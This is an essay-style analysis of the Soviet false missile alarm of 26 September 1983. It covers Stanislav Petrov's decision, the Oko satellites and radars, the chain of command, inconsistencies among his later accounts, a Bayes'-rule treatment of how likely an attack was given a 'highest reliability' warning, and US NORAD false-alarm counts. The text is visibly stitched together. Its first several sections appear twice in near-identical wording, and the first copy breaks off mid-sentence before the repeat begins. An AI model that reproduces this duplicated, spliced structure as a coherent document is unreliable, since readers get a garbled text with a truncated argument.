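# Judging a Nuclear Attack Warning Without Confirmation: The Soviet False Alarm of 26 September 1983

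## The Soviet warning system and the false alarm of 26 September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, commanded the satellite control centre that night. He had a few minutes to assess the warning and no second source that could confirm or refute it. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The story became public in the 1990s, and Western newspapers came to call Petrov the man who saved the world.

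The Soviet warning system produced a fair number of false alarms. The arms-control researcher Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites accounts in which alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, though the military leadership took the one of 26 September 1983 more seriously than most. The 1983 alarm also raises a problem about evidence. Petrov turned out to be right, but that does not show that he had good reason to think he was. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and Petrov later said the odds had seemed 50-50 to him that night. To judge what the evidence in front of him supported, and what an officer that unsure should report, we need to know what the equipment could detect and when, who stood above Petrov in the chain of command, and how much of the story we have only from him.

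### Satellites and radars

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly from a silo in the northern United States to a target in the Soviet Union. Its engines burn only for the first few minutes. The warheads then coast, and a defender on the ground cannot see them until they rise above the horizon. A warning system can therefore detect the flame at the start of the flight or the warheads towards the end, and Soviet designers decided to do both. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the plan to a 1972 draft design that combined satellites with a ring of radars.

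Early-warning satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's exhaust within about a minute or two of launch. The Soviet satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites flew in elongated orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields from near the top of the orbit, where a satellite moves slowly. They viewed the fields from the side, along the edge of the Earth, because their sensors could detect a burning engine against the black of space but not against the planet's surface. According to Podvig, each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across, which directed light to a solid-state infrared sensor. Several smaller telescopes probably provided a wide-angle view in infrared and visible light, which the operators used as an auxiliary channel.

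The satellites sent their pictures in real time to a ground station called Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. A computer there processed the data and produced an assessment, while human operators could look at the picture for themselves. The computer and the operators relied on data from the same satellites, which affects how much weight to give a disagreement between them.

The system began limited operations in 1978, and the military formally accepted it for service in December 1982, only nine months before the alarm. Podvig counts seven satellites in working order by then, while *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives nine. Only Cosmos 1382 matters for the night of the alarm, because it was that satellite's turn to watch the United States, from an altitude of almost 32,000 kilometres.

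The lower layer was ground radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflections. It detects incoming missiles only after they rise above its horizon, many minutes after launch. By January 1979 the Soviet Union had early-warning radars at six sites around its borders. The oldest two were at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and at Skrunda in Latvia. Their locations suggest to Podvig that they were meant to detect missiles launched from American territory and from submarines in the northern seas. Two larger radars, at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan, entered service in 1984 and 1985, after the false alarm. The radars used a different physical principle from the satellites and measured trajectories more accurately, which helped in estimating the size of an attack.

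The 1972 plan had also included over-the-horizon radars, which would have been very useful to Petrov. These radars bounce their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and in principle could have detected launches in the United States almost as soon as the satellites did. They disappointed their builders and never played a significant role, so in practice the Soviet Union relied on satellites alone to track the first half of a missile's flight.

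Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and that satellites extended this to perhaps 30. A missile from Montana would take half an hour to arrive, so the radars could detect it roughly 15 minutes after launch at the earliest. Until then, the operators would have seen an empty radar screen whether or not an attack was under way.

The satellite system also sorted its alarms by size, into categories that Podvig gives as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". He takes these labels from photographs of a second satellite command centre, in the Far East, which came into use long after 1983, so Petrov's screens may have shown different words. Petrov remembered only two messages, "launch" for one missile and "missile strike" for several. Five missiles would presumably have counted as a group.

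### From the control room to the General Staff

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division of the Third Early-Warning Army. The army's other divisions ran the radars from their own command centres. Satellite and radar information therefore seem to have first come together one level above Petrov, at the army's command post. Officers there added their own assessment and passed the result to the Main Command Centre of the Air Defence Forces, which then informed the command centre of the General Staff.

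Only the General Staff could start a response. Its duty officer could call the country's leaders on a dedicated secure network, and Podvig believes the call would have had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. These three had the power to retaliate, and he thinks they would have waited to do so until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

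Petrov was thus a long way from any launch order. The system could also send alarms up the chain without him, although in the popular version of the story the leadership would have learned of an attack only if he chose to tell them. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), one of the earliest long interviews with him in English, he explained that a report of a lone rocket did not usually go straight to the General Staff and its electronic command system, Krokus. That night the reports came so fast that an alert went there automatically before he could judge whether they were genuine. He still had to tell his superiors whether he thought the missiles on their screens were real.

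### The night of the alarm

Relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn. On 1 September Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and NATO was about to hold an exercise, Able Archer 83, that would rehearse the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. The KGB's "main objective" since 1981 had been "not to miss" American preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by Yuri Andropov, then its head, which the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian KGB files. By 1983 Andropov led the country, and in June he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two sides were nearing a "dangerous 'red line'" and could reach war by miscalculation (National Security Archive,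 2013). However, a historical study by the CIA (1997) called the talk of an approaching war exaggerated, since American and Soviet forces were not facing each other anywhere in a crisis likely to escalate. An officer on duty that September therefore had grounds to think war more likely than in a calm year, but knew of no current confrontation that would explain why it should begin that night.

Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), a short history from a Harvard project, lists him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time improving the warning system's software and took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with how the system ran. Knight Ridder, an American news agency, interviewed him in December 2004. According to the version in the Sun Journal, he had written the emergency protocol himself and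 had 120 people under him that night, 80 technicians and 40 officers, in a gymnasium-sized hall that he overlooked from a mezzanine.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red panel lit up with a single word, which Petrov gave as "launch" in the BBC's thirtieth-anniversary interview, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). English versions of his story sometimes have "start", probably because the Russian word *start* covers both. The computer reported that a missile had left a base in the United States and rated the reliability of the report "highest". Petrov remembered sitting still for some seconds, staring at the screen. In the 1999 interview he spoke of 15 seconds of shock in the room. The staff jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

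About a minute after the first siren, another sounded and the system reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The accounts do not give a time for each, but Podvig writes that the whole series was complete within "a few minutes". The system identified the missiles as Minutemen, the standard American land-based type, and placed the launches at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The message on the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". By this point the automatic alert had gone up the chain of command and, as far as Podvig can establish, had reached the General Staff. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's later account that officers there were already calling him for more information.

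Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The target had also passed all of the computer's own checks, which Petrov told the BBC numbered 28 or 29. Only the people watching the satellite picture disagreed, because they could see no missiles. Petrov described them as a support service, and the protocol required the decision to follow the computer's readout. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but everyone understood that each second he took left the leadership with less time.

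By his account in 1999, Petrov made up his mind less than five minutes after the alarm began. He had a telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other, and another officer at the centre was shouting at him down the line to stay calm and do his job. He told the duty officer at headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

He then had to wait, because he had no way to check at Serpukhov-15 whether he had been right. He told the BBC that he became sure only 23 minutes later, when no explosions had come. The figure is plausible, since five minutes to decide and 23 to wait add up to 28, close to the flight time of a missile from Montana.

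A high-level commission reported to the minister of defence that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, so the system had registered sunlight as rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors praised him at first. The investigators then pressed him on why he had not kept up the log during the alarm, and he answered that he had a phone in one hand, an intercom in the other and no third hand. He received no reward and was reprimanded for the logbook.

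### The reasons Petrov gave

Petrov explained his decision many times over some 16 years, and the explanation varied from one interview to the next. His stated grounds were these:

- Five missiles were too few. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and in 1999 he recalled thinking that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". He repeated the point to Knight Ridder in 2004.
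- The warning system was immature. In the 1999 interview he said that it had gone into service in a rush, and he called it "raw".
- The ground radars showed no attack. He gave this reason in 1999 and again in 2015, to the Associated Press, in an interview that appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*. There he added that he knew the radars to be more reliable than the satellites.
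- An attack made no political sense. Relations with the United States could not have been worse, he said in 2004, but an American leader would have to be "completely crazy" to launch one like this.
- The visual operators had registered no missiles. This appears in the BBC interview of 2013.
- The alarm was suspiciously clean. Also in 2013, he said that he doubted whether a target could really have passed all 28 or 29 checks under those circumstances.
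- He had a feeling. "I had a funny feeling in my gut", he said in 1999, and an undated profile, South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, also has him trusting his intuition.

These reasons are of different kinds. The number of missiles and the politics concern how an American attack would look and how likely one was. The immaturity of the system and the oddly perfect checks concern how far to trust the computer, regardless of what the Americans were doing. The points about the radars and the visual operators amount to a claim that other observers had looked and found nothing. The gut feeling is harder to classify, because it could have been separate evidence or just how the other reasons felt to a tired man at half past midnight.

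He was much more consistent about how confident he had been. He told Knight Ridder that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and he gave the figure of 50-50 in the BBC interview and both 2015 interviews. These accounts don't fit the image of an expert who immediately recognized a machine's mistake. If we take him at his word, he told headquarters in a firm voice something he thought was about as likely to be false as true.

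### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts' most basic disagreement is whether Petrov reported anything at all. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says that he called the duty officer at headquarters and reported a system malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". In every other detailed account he makes a call, to his commander according to the Associated Press, to his superiors according to Knight Ridder, and to the command centre of the early-warning army according to Podvig.

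I think the contradiction is largely verbal, and it clears up once one separates two things that "reporting" can mean.

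## The Soviet warning system and the false alarm of 26 September 1983

On 26 September 1983, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, commanded the satellite control centre that night. He had a few minutes to assess the warning and no second source that could confirm or rule out an attack, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The story became public in the 1990s, and Western newspapers came to call Petrov the man who saved the world.

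The Soviet warning system produced a fair number of false alarms. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites accounts in which alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, though the military leadership took the one on 26 September 1983 more seriously than most. Petrov turned out to be right, but that does not show that he had good reason to think he was. A coin toss would have given the right answer half the time, and Petrov himself later put the odds at 50-50. We therefore need to ask what the evidence in front of him supported, and what an officer should report when he is that unsure. The answers depend on what the equipment could detect and when, who stood above Petrov in the chain of command, and how much of the story comes only from him.

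### Satellites and radars

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly from a silo in the northern United States to a target in the Soviet Union. Its engines burn only for the first few minutes. The warheads then coast through space, and a defender on the ground cannot see them until they rise above the horizon. A warning system can therefore look for the flame early in the flight or the warheads near the end, and Soviet designers decided to do both. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the plan to a 1972 draft design that combined satellites with a network of radars.

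An early-warning satellite detects a missile by the infrared light of its exhaust, within a minute or two of launch. The Soviet satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites flew on elongated orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields from near the top of the orbit, where a satellite moves slowly. They viewed the fields from the side, along the edge of the Earth, because their sensors could detect a burning engine against the black of space but not against the planet's surface. According to Podvig, each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and a solid-state infrared sensor. Several smaller telescopes probably provided a wide-angle view in infrared and visible light, which the operators used as an auxiliary channel.

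The satellites sent their pictures in real time to Serpukhov-15, a ground station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. A computer there processed the data and produced an assessment, while human operators could look at the pictures themselves. Both relied on data from the same satellites, which affects how much weight a disagreement between them deserves.

The warning system began limited operations in 1978, and the military formally accepted it for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Sources differ on how many satellites it had by then. Podvig counts seven in working order, while *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives nine. On the night of the alarm, the satellite assigned to watch the United States was Cosmos 1382, at an altitude of almost 32,000 kilometres.

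The lower layer consisted of ground radars, which send out radio pulses and pick up their reflections. They can detect incoming missiles only after the missiles rise above the horizon, many minutes after launch. By January 1979 the Soviet Union had early-warning radars at six sites, most of them near its borders. The two oldest were at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and at Skrunda in Latvia. Their locations suggest to Podvig that they were meant to detect missiles launched from American territory and from submarines in the northern seas. Two larger radars, at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan, entered service in 1984 and 1985, after the false alarm. Ground radars worked on different physical principles from the satellites and measured trajectories more accurately, which helped in estimating the size of an attack.

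The 1972 plan had also included over-the-horizon radars, which would have been very useful to Petrov. These radars bounce their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and in principle they could have detected launches in the United States almost as soon as the satellites did. They disappointed their builders and never played a significant role, so in practice the Soviet Union relied on satellites alone to track the first half of a missile's flight.

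Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and that satellites extended this to perhaps 30. A missile from Montana would take half an hour to arrive, so the radars could detect it roughly 15 minutes after launch at the earliest. Until then, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way.

The satellite system also sorted its alarms by the size of the apparent attack. Podvig lists the categories as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Five missiles would presumably have counted as a group. He takes these labels from photographs of a second satellite command centre, in the Far East, which came into use long after 1983, so Petrov's screens may have shown different words. Petrov remembered only two messages, "launch" at first and "missile strike" once there were several missiles.

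### From the control room to the General Staff

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division of the Third Early-Warning Army, whose other divisions ran the radars. Satellite and radar information therefore seems to have been first combined one level above Petrov, at the army's command post. The army's officers added their own assessment and passed the result to the Main Command Centre of the Air Defence Forces, which informed the command centre of the General Staff.

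A response could begin only at the General Staff, where the duty officer could call the country's leaders on a dedicated secure network. Podvig believes the call would have had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. These were the people with the power to retaliate, and he thinks they would have waited to do so until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

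Petrov was thus a long way from any launch order. The system could also send alarms up the chain without him, as he explained in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), so he was not quite the gatekeeper of the popular story, in which the leadership would learn of an attack only if he chose to tell them. A report of a lone rocket did not usually go straight to the General Staff and its electronic command system, Krokus. That night the reports came so fast that an alert had already gone there automatically before he could judge whether they were genuine. His remaining task was to say whether he thought the attack was real.

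### The night of the alarm

Relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn. On 1 September Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and NATO was about to hold an exercise, Able Archer 83, that would rehearse the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for some time. According to a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the service's "main objective" since 1981 had been "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive 2018, from Ukrainian KGB files). By 1983 Andropov led the country, and in June he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two sides were nearing a "dangerous 'red line'" and could reach war by miscalculation (National Security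 Archive 2013). However, the CIA (1997), in a historical study, called the talk of an approaching war exaggerated, because the superpowers were not facing each other anywhere in a crisis likely to escalate to nuclear war. An officer on duty that September therefore had grounds to think war more likely than in a calm year, but there was no confrontation under way that would explain why it should begin that night.

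Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), a short history from the Harvard project Russia Matters, gives his post as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's software and took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with how it ran. A Knight Ridder article in the Sun Journal, based on a December 2004 interview with him, adds that he had written the emergency protocol himself. According to the article, he had 120 people under him that night, 80 technicians and 40 officers, in a gymnasium-sized hall that he overlooked from a mezzanine.

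Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red panel lit up with a word that Petrov gave as "launch" in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview for the thirtieth anniversary. Other English versions of his story have "start", probably because the Russian word *start* covers both. The computer indicated that a missile had left a base in the United States, and it rated the reliability of the warning "highest". Petrov remembered sitting still for some seconds, staring at the screen. In the 1999 interview he spoke of 15 seconds of shock in the room. The staff jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

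About a minute after the first siren, another sounded for a second missile, and reports of a third, fourth and fifth followed. The accounts do not give a time for each, and Podvig says only that the report of several missiles came "a few minutes" after the first. The system identified them as Minutemen, the standard American land-based missile, and placed the launches at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The message on the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The alert automatically went up the chain of command, reaching the General Staff as far as Podvig can establish. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's later account that officers there were calling him to ask for more information.

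Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The target had also passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's own checks, by the count he gave the BBC. Only the people watching the satellite picture disagreed, because they could see no missiles. The protocol gave their view little weight. Petrov described them as a support service, whereas the decision had to follow the computer's readout. No rule set how long he could think before reporting, but everyone understood that each second he took left the leadership less time.

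Petrov said in 1999 that he made up his mind less than five minutes after the alarm began. He had a telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other, and another officer at the facility was shouting at him over the phone to stay calm and do his job. He told the duty officer at headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

Petrov then had to wait, because he had no way to check his decision from Serpukhov-15. He told the BBC that he became sure he had been right only 23 minutes later, when no explosions had come. That figure is plausible, since five minutes to decide and 23 to wait add up to 28, close to the flight time of a missile from Montana.

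A high-level commission investigated and reported to the minister of defence. It reportedly found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, so the system mistook sunlight for rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors praised him at first. The investigators then pressed him on why he had written nothing down during the alarm, and he answered that he had a phone in one hand, the intercom in the other, and no third hand. By his later accounts, he received a reprimand over the logbook and no reward.

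### The reasons Petrov gave

Petrov explained his decision many times between 1999 and 2015, and the explanation varied from one interview to the next. His stated grounds were these:

- Five missiles were too few. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and in 1999 he recalled thinking that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". The same point appears in the Knight Ridder interview of 2004.
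- The warning system was immature. In the 1999 interview he said that it had gone into service in a rush, and he called it "raw".
- The ground radars showed no attack. He gave this reason in 1999 and again in 2015, to the Associated Press, in an interview that appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*. According to that article, he knew the radars to be more reliable than the satellites.
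- An attack made no political sense. Relations with the United States could not have been worse, he said in 2004, but to launch an attack like this one "would have to be completely crazy".
- The visual operators had registered no missiles. This appears in the BBC interview of 2013.
- The alarm was suspiciously clean. Also in 2013, he said that he had doubted whether a target could really pass all 28 or 29 checks under those circumstances.
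- He had a feeling. "I had a funny feeling in my gut", he said in 1999, and an undated profile, South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, also has him trusting his intuition.

These reasons are of different kinds. The number of missiles and the politics concern what an American attack would look like and how likely one was. The immaturity of the system and the oddly perfect checks concern how far to trust the computer, whatever the Americans were doing. The points about the radars and the visual operators amount to a claim that other observers had looked and found nothing. The gut feeling is harder to classify. It could have been a separate piece of evidence, or it could have been the other reasons, felt by a man who had no time to set them out.

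Petrov was much more consistent about his confidence. He told Knight Ridder that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. The figure of 50-50 appears in the BBC article, the Associated Press interview and *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), a *Time* obituary that draws on a 2015 telephone interview. If we take him at his word, he firmly told headquarters that the alarm was false when he thought there was only about an even chance that he was right, which doesn't fit the image of an expert who saw the machine's mistake at once.

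### Where the accounts disagree

The most basic disagreement among the accounts is whether Petrov reported anything at all. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says that he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". But he makes a call in the Associated Press, Knight Ridder and *Time* versions, and Podvig also writes that he told the command centre of the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

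The contradiction probably comes from two meanings of "reporting". The word can mean confirming an attack, which the protocol demanded and Petrov did not do, or giving headquarters an assessment, which he did. The automatic alert supports this reading, because if his superiors already had the alarm and were asking him about it, he could hardly have stayed silent. When he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain, he must have meant a report that the missiles were real.

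Petrov's accounts of what was on his mind are harder to reconcile. In the summer of 2015 he told *Time* that he thought the chances were even but "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war". A film about the incident had just given its Petrov that same thought, but that year he told the Associated Press that he "didn't have time to think" about any such thing because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. In the Associated Press account he weighed the evidence and narrowly favoured a malfunction, whereas in *Time* he found the evidence evenly balanced and let the consequences of a mistake determine what he reported. Nothing on record shows which memory is more accurate, and under that much pressure he may well have done some of both.

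Petrov said that he decided in less than five minutes, partly because the ground radars had detected nothing, but a missile from Montana would not have risen above a radar's horizon until about 15 minutes into its flight. Directly after his claim, the Washington Post reported that the radars would spot missiles only some minutes after the satellites had. Even the longer estimates of his decision time, in the South China Morning Post and from Russia Matters, give him no more than ten minutes, which is still too short for a missile to have come into the radars' view.

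There are several possible explanations for this. He may have confused what he knew when he made the decision with what he learned while waiting afterward. Radar showing no missiles about ten minutes after his call would have been important new evidence, and it would have been natural to remember it later as one of his reasons. The word "radar" may also be a mistake. The BBC says "satellite radar operators" saw no missiles, but the Soviet system had no such job. The phrase looks like a garbled reference to the staff who watched the satellite's pictures, who could have reported what they saw within five minutes. Or he may have added a plausible reason over years of retelling the story.

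Smaller details also vary. He waited 15 minutes for the missiles in a 2004 account and 23 in a 2013 account. He was "not sweating" in the Knight Ridder account and "drenched in sweat" in the South China Morning Post, which also raises the number of computer checks to more than 30. Nothing important depends on these differences, but they suggest that one should not rely heavily on the exact wording of a recollection given 15 or 30 years after the event.

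### What the record rests on

Almost everything known about the night comes from memoirs and interviews. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the 1983 false alarm public, and his memoirs appeared in a Russian military-history journal in 1993. Podvig relies on them for his account of the leadership's concern and the commission's finding about the software. The rating of "highest", the wording of the call and the reasons behind it seem to come from Petrov's own account.

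Several accounts of the alarm rely mostly on one witness, Petrov, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation. Russia Matters takes most of its account from *The Dead Hand* (2009), a book by the American journalist David Hoffman, and Podvig cites the same book for the alarm and for Petrov's reasons. Hoffman had interviewed Petrov, and he also wrote the 1999 Washington Post article.

One semi-official Russian history of the missile-defence and space forces dates the episode to July 1983, possibly by mistake. The satellite's position supports the September date. Forden and colleagues calculated that, at the moment of the alarm, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom and on into space would have met the sun, and they link such an alignment to the days around the autumn equinox.

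## What a "highest reliability" warning says about the chance of an attack

Petrov told Time in 2015 that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, and that the satellites had reported the rockets "with the highest degree of certainty". Yet he gave the report only an even chance of being true. His estimate can be consistent with the reported certainty, because "reliable" can mean several things.

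### Three meanings of "reliable"

A warning system can be called reliable because it rarely misses an attack or because it rarely raises a false alarm. Both are properties of the equipment, and an engineer can try to estimate them without knowing anything about American intentions. But an officer needs to know how likely an attack is, given that the alarm has gone off. That depends on both the equipment and how likely an attack was before the alarm.

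A warning system can avoid one kind of error entirely and still be useless, like a siren that sounds every night and so never misses an attack, or one that is disconnected and so never raises a false alarm. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, identifies two possible mistakes: failing to strike back when under attack, and striking back when there is no attack. Marsh says that making one less likely always makes the other more likely. That is true for a given set of sensor data, where the designer can only choose how strong a signal must be to count as an attack, but a better sensor can reduce both errors.

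After a run of false alerts in 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated the US warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections, and called this balance "a continuing problem". Designers who fear a surprise attack above all will presumably lean towards sensitivity and accept more false alarms.

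### What the rating could not count

The accounts of the night do not explain how the Soviet computer arrived at its rating. Hart and Goldwater describe how American satellites of the period did a similar job. The satellites observed the infrared signature of a possible missile and compared it with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches. The Soviet program very probably did something comparable, since Petrov spoke of 28 or 29 checks that a target had to pass. Such a rating measures how closely a signal fits the program's model of a launch. It is weak evidence of an attack if something other than a launch can produce the same fit, and Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give similar infrared readings.

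A program can allow for such lookalikes only if its programmers thought of them. Otherwise, sunlight that looks enough like rocket exhaust will pass the checks for rocket exhaust, and the closer the resemblance, the higher the rating. The computer could therefore have applied its criteria correctly and still displayed "highest" for a reflection.

The same gap exists in more ordinary equipment. *False Alarms*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *Electronic Design*, says manufacturers typically specify no more than 2 percent false alarms, a figure that mainly reflects the signal-to-noise ratio. The figure leaves out operator mistakes, software errors, intermittent glitches and environmental conditions, which the article says cause trouble far more often than 2 percent of the time.

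Some errors arise outside the sensors. In June 1980 a faulty chip in American communications equipment replaced some zeros in a message with 2s, and displays at command posts showed hundreds of incoming missiles that no satellite or radar had detected. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* groups this case with a 1979 incident in which a training tape ran on the warning computers. A confidence rating calculated from the sensors' data could not have accounted for either fault.

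### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule connects the performance of the equipment with the probability of an attack. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this alarm if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there is none. The odds before the alarm come from the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

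The numbers in this example are made up to keep it simple. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, the system detects 95 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm of this kind on 1 night in 1,000. The example treats the five reported launches as a single alarm and ignores what their number might indicate about American plans.

The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950, which is strong evidence by most standards. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999, so the odds after the alarm are about 0.095 to 1, a probability of about 9 percent. That is nearly 900 times the probability before the alarm, but the alarm is still probably false.

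Out of ten million such nights, 1,000 would bring an attack, and the system would detect 950 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other nights. An officer would therefore hear the alarm on about 11,000 nights, and only 950 of those would bring an attack.

The example's conclusion is only as good as its inputs. If the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100 and the system raises such a false alarm on only 1 night in 100,000, the odds of an attack after the alarm are about 960 to 1. Changing either number alone is enough to reverse the conclusion:

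| Chance of attack that night | Chance of such a false alarm that night | Odds of attack after the alarm | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 to 1 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 960 to 1 | 99.9% |

The panel, the siren and the word "highest" could be the same in all four rows. An officer who reads the rating as the probability of an attack skips the calculation and, in effect, assumes that the bottom row applies.

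Suppose the programmers calculate a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 nights, which is correct if they have thought of everything. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that they have overlooked something that triggers the alarm on 1 night in 100. The overall chance of a false alarm on a given night is then about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible oversight. Lowering the calculated rate to 1 in a million would barely change the overall chance.

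### How often the American system raised alarms

No comparable Soviet statistics are public, but the American record gives some idea of how often such alarms occur. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, evaluated warnings in stages. At the lowest stage, duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to look at the data. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

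Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The 2023 reconstruction *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives rounded figures of 1,500 to 2,000 events a year, with fewer than 100 judged potentially threatening. Those figures fit 1979 but are too low for 1980. At the rate of its first half, 1980 would have had more than 4,300 routine conferences and nearly 140 about possible threats.

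Over those 18 months, 147 possible threats led to four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. One of the four followed the faulty chip. Another came after someone accidentally fed simulated data of a mass raid into NORAD's computers. The third came in October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, wrongly identified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, an incident the National Security Archive has also documented. In the fourth case, the sensors correctly detected missiles, but the Soviet Union had fired them from the Kuril Islands to train its troops.

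How often the system "raised a false alarm" therefore depends on which stage one counts. The 78 possible threats in 1979 came to about one every five nights. An alarm that common has a likelihood ratio of only about 4, which, with the example's starting odds, would put the chance of an attack at around 1 in 2,250. Threat assessment conferences were much rarer, at six in seven years, or about one every 430 nights. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses figures for 1977 to 1983 that show two conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. These six are probably the same events that Marsh calls the false alarms of 1978, 1979 and 1980.

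Barrett and colleagues regard Petrov's alarm as roughly equivalent to one that reached this middle stage. Putting 1 in 430 into the worked example in place of 1 in 1,000 lowers the probability of an attack from 9 percent to about 4 percent. The American record suggests that the example, if anything, overstated the probability of an attack. It can't establish the Soviet false-alarm rate, because the Soviet satellites were newer and viewed the missile fields from an unusual angle.

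The growing number of conferences is also poor evidence that the danger was increasing. Marsh points out that the counts rose partly because NORAD had more sensitive sensors to calibrate, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the rules for calling a conference.

The conference statistics also omit the errors that matter most here. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, on 28 May 1980 one command post's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles and another's showed 9,000. The displays cleared within seconds and no one called a conference, so the statistics don't include this error.

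### Models of accidental war

Researchers have used these counts to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a war. They ask what leaders might do in response to a false alarm, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the alarm was false. But their models are the main published attempts to quantify false alarms, and they show which of the numbers are based on data.
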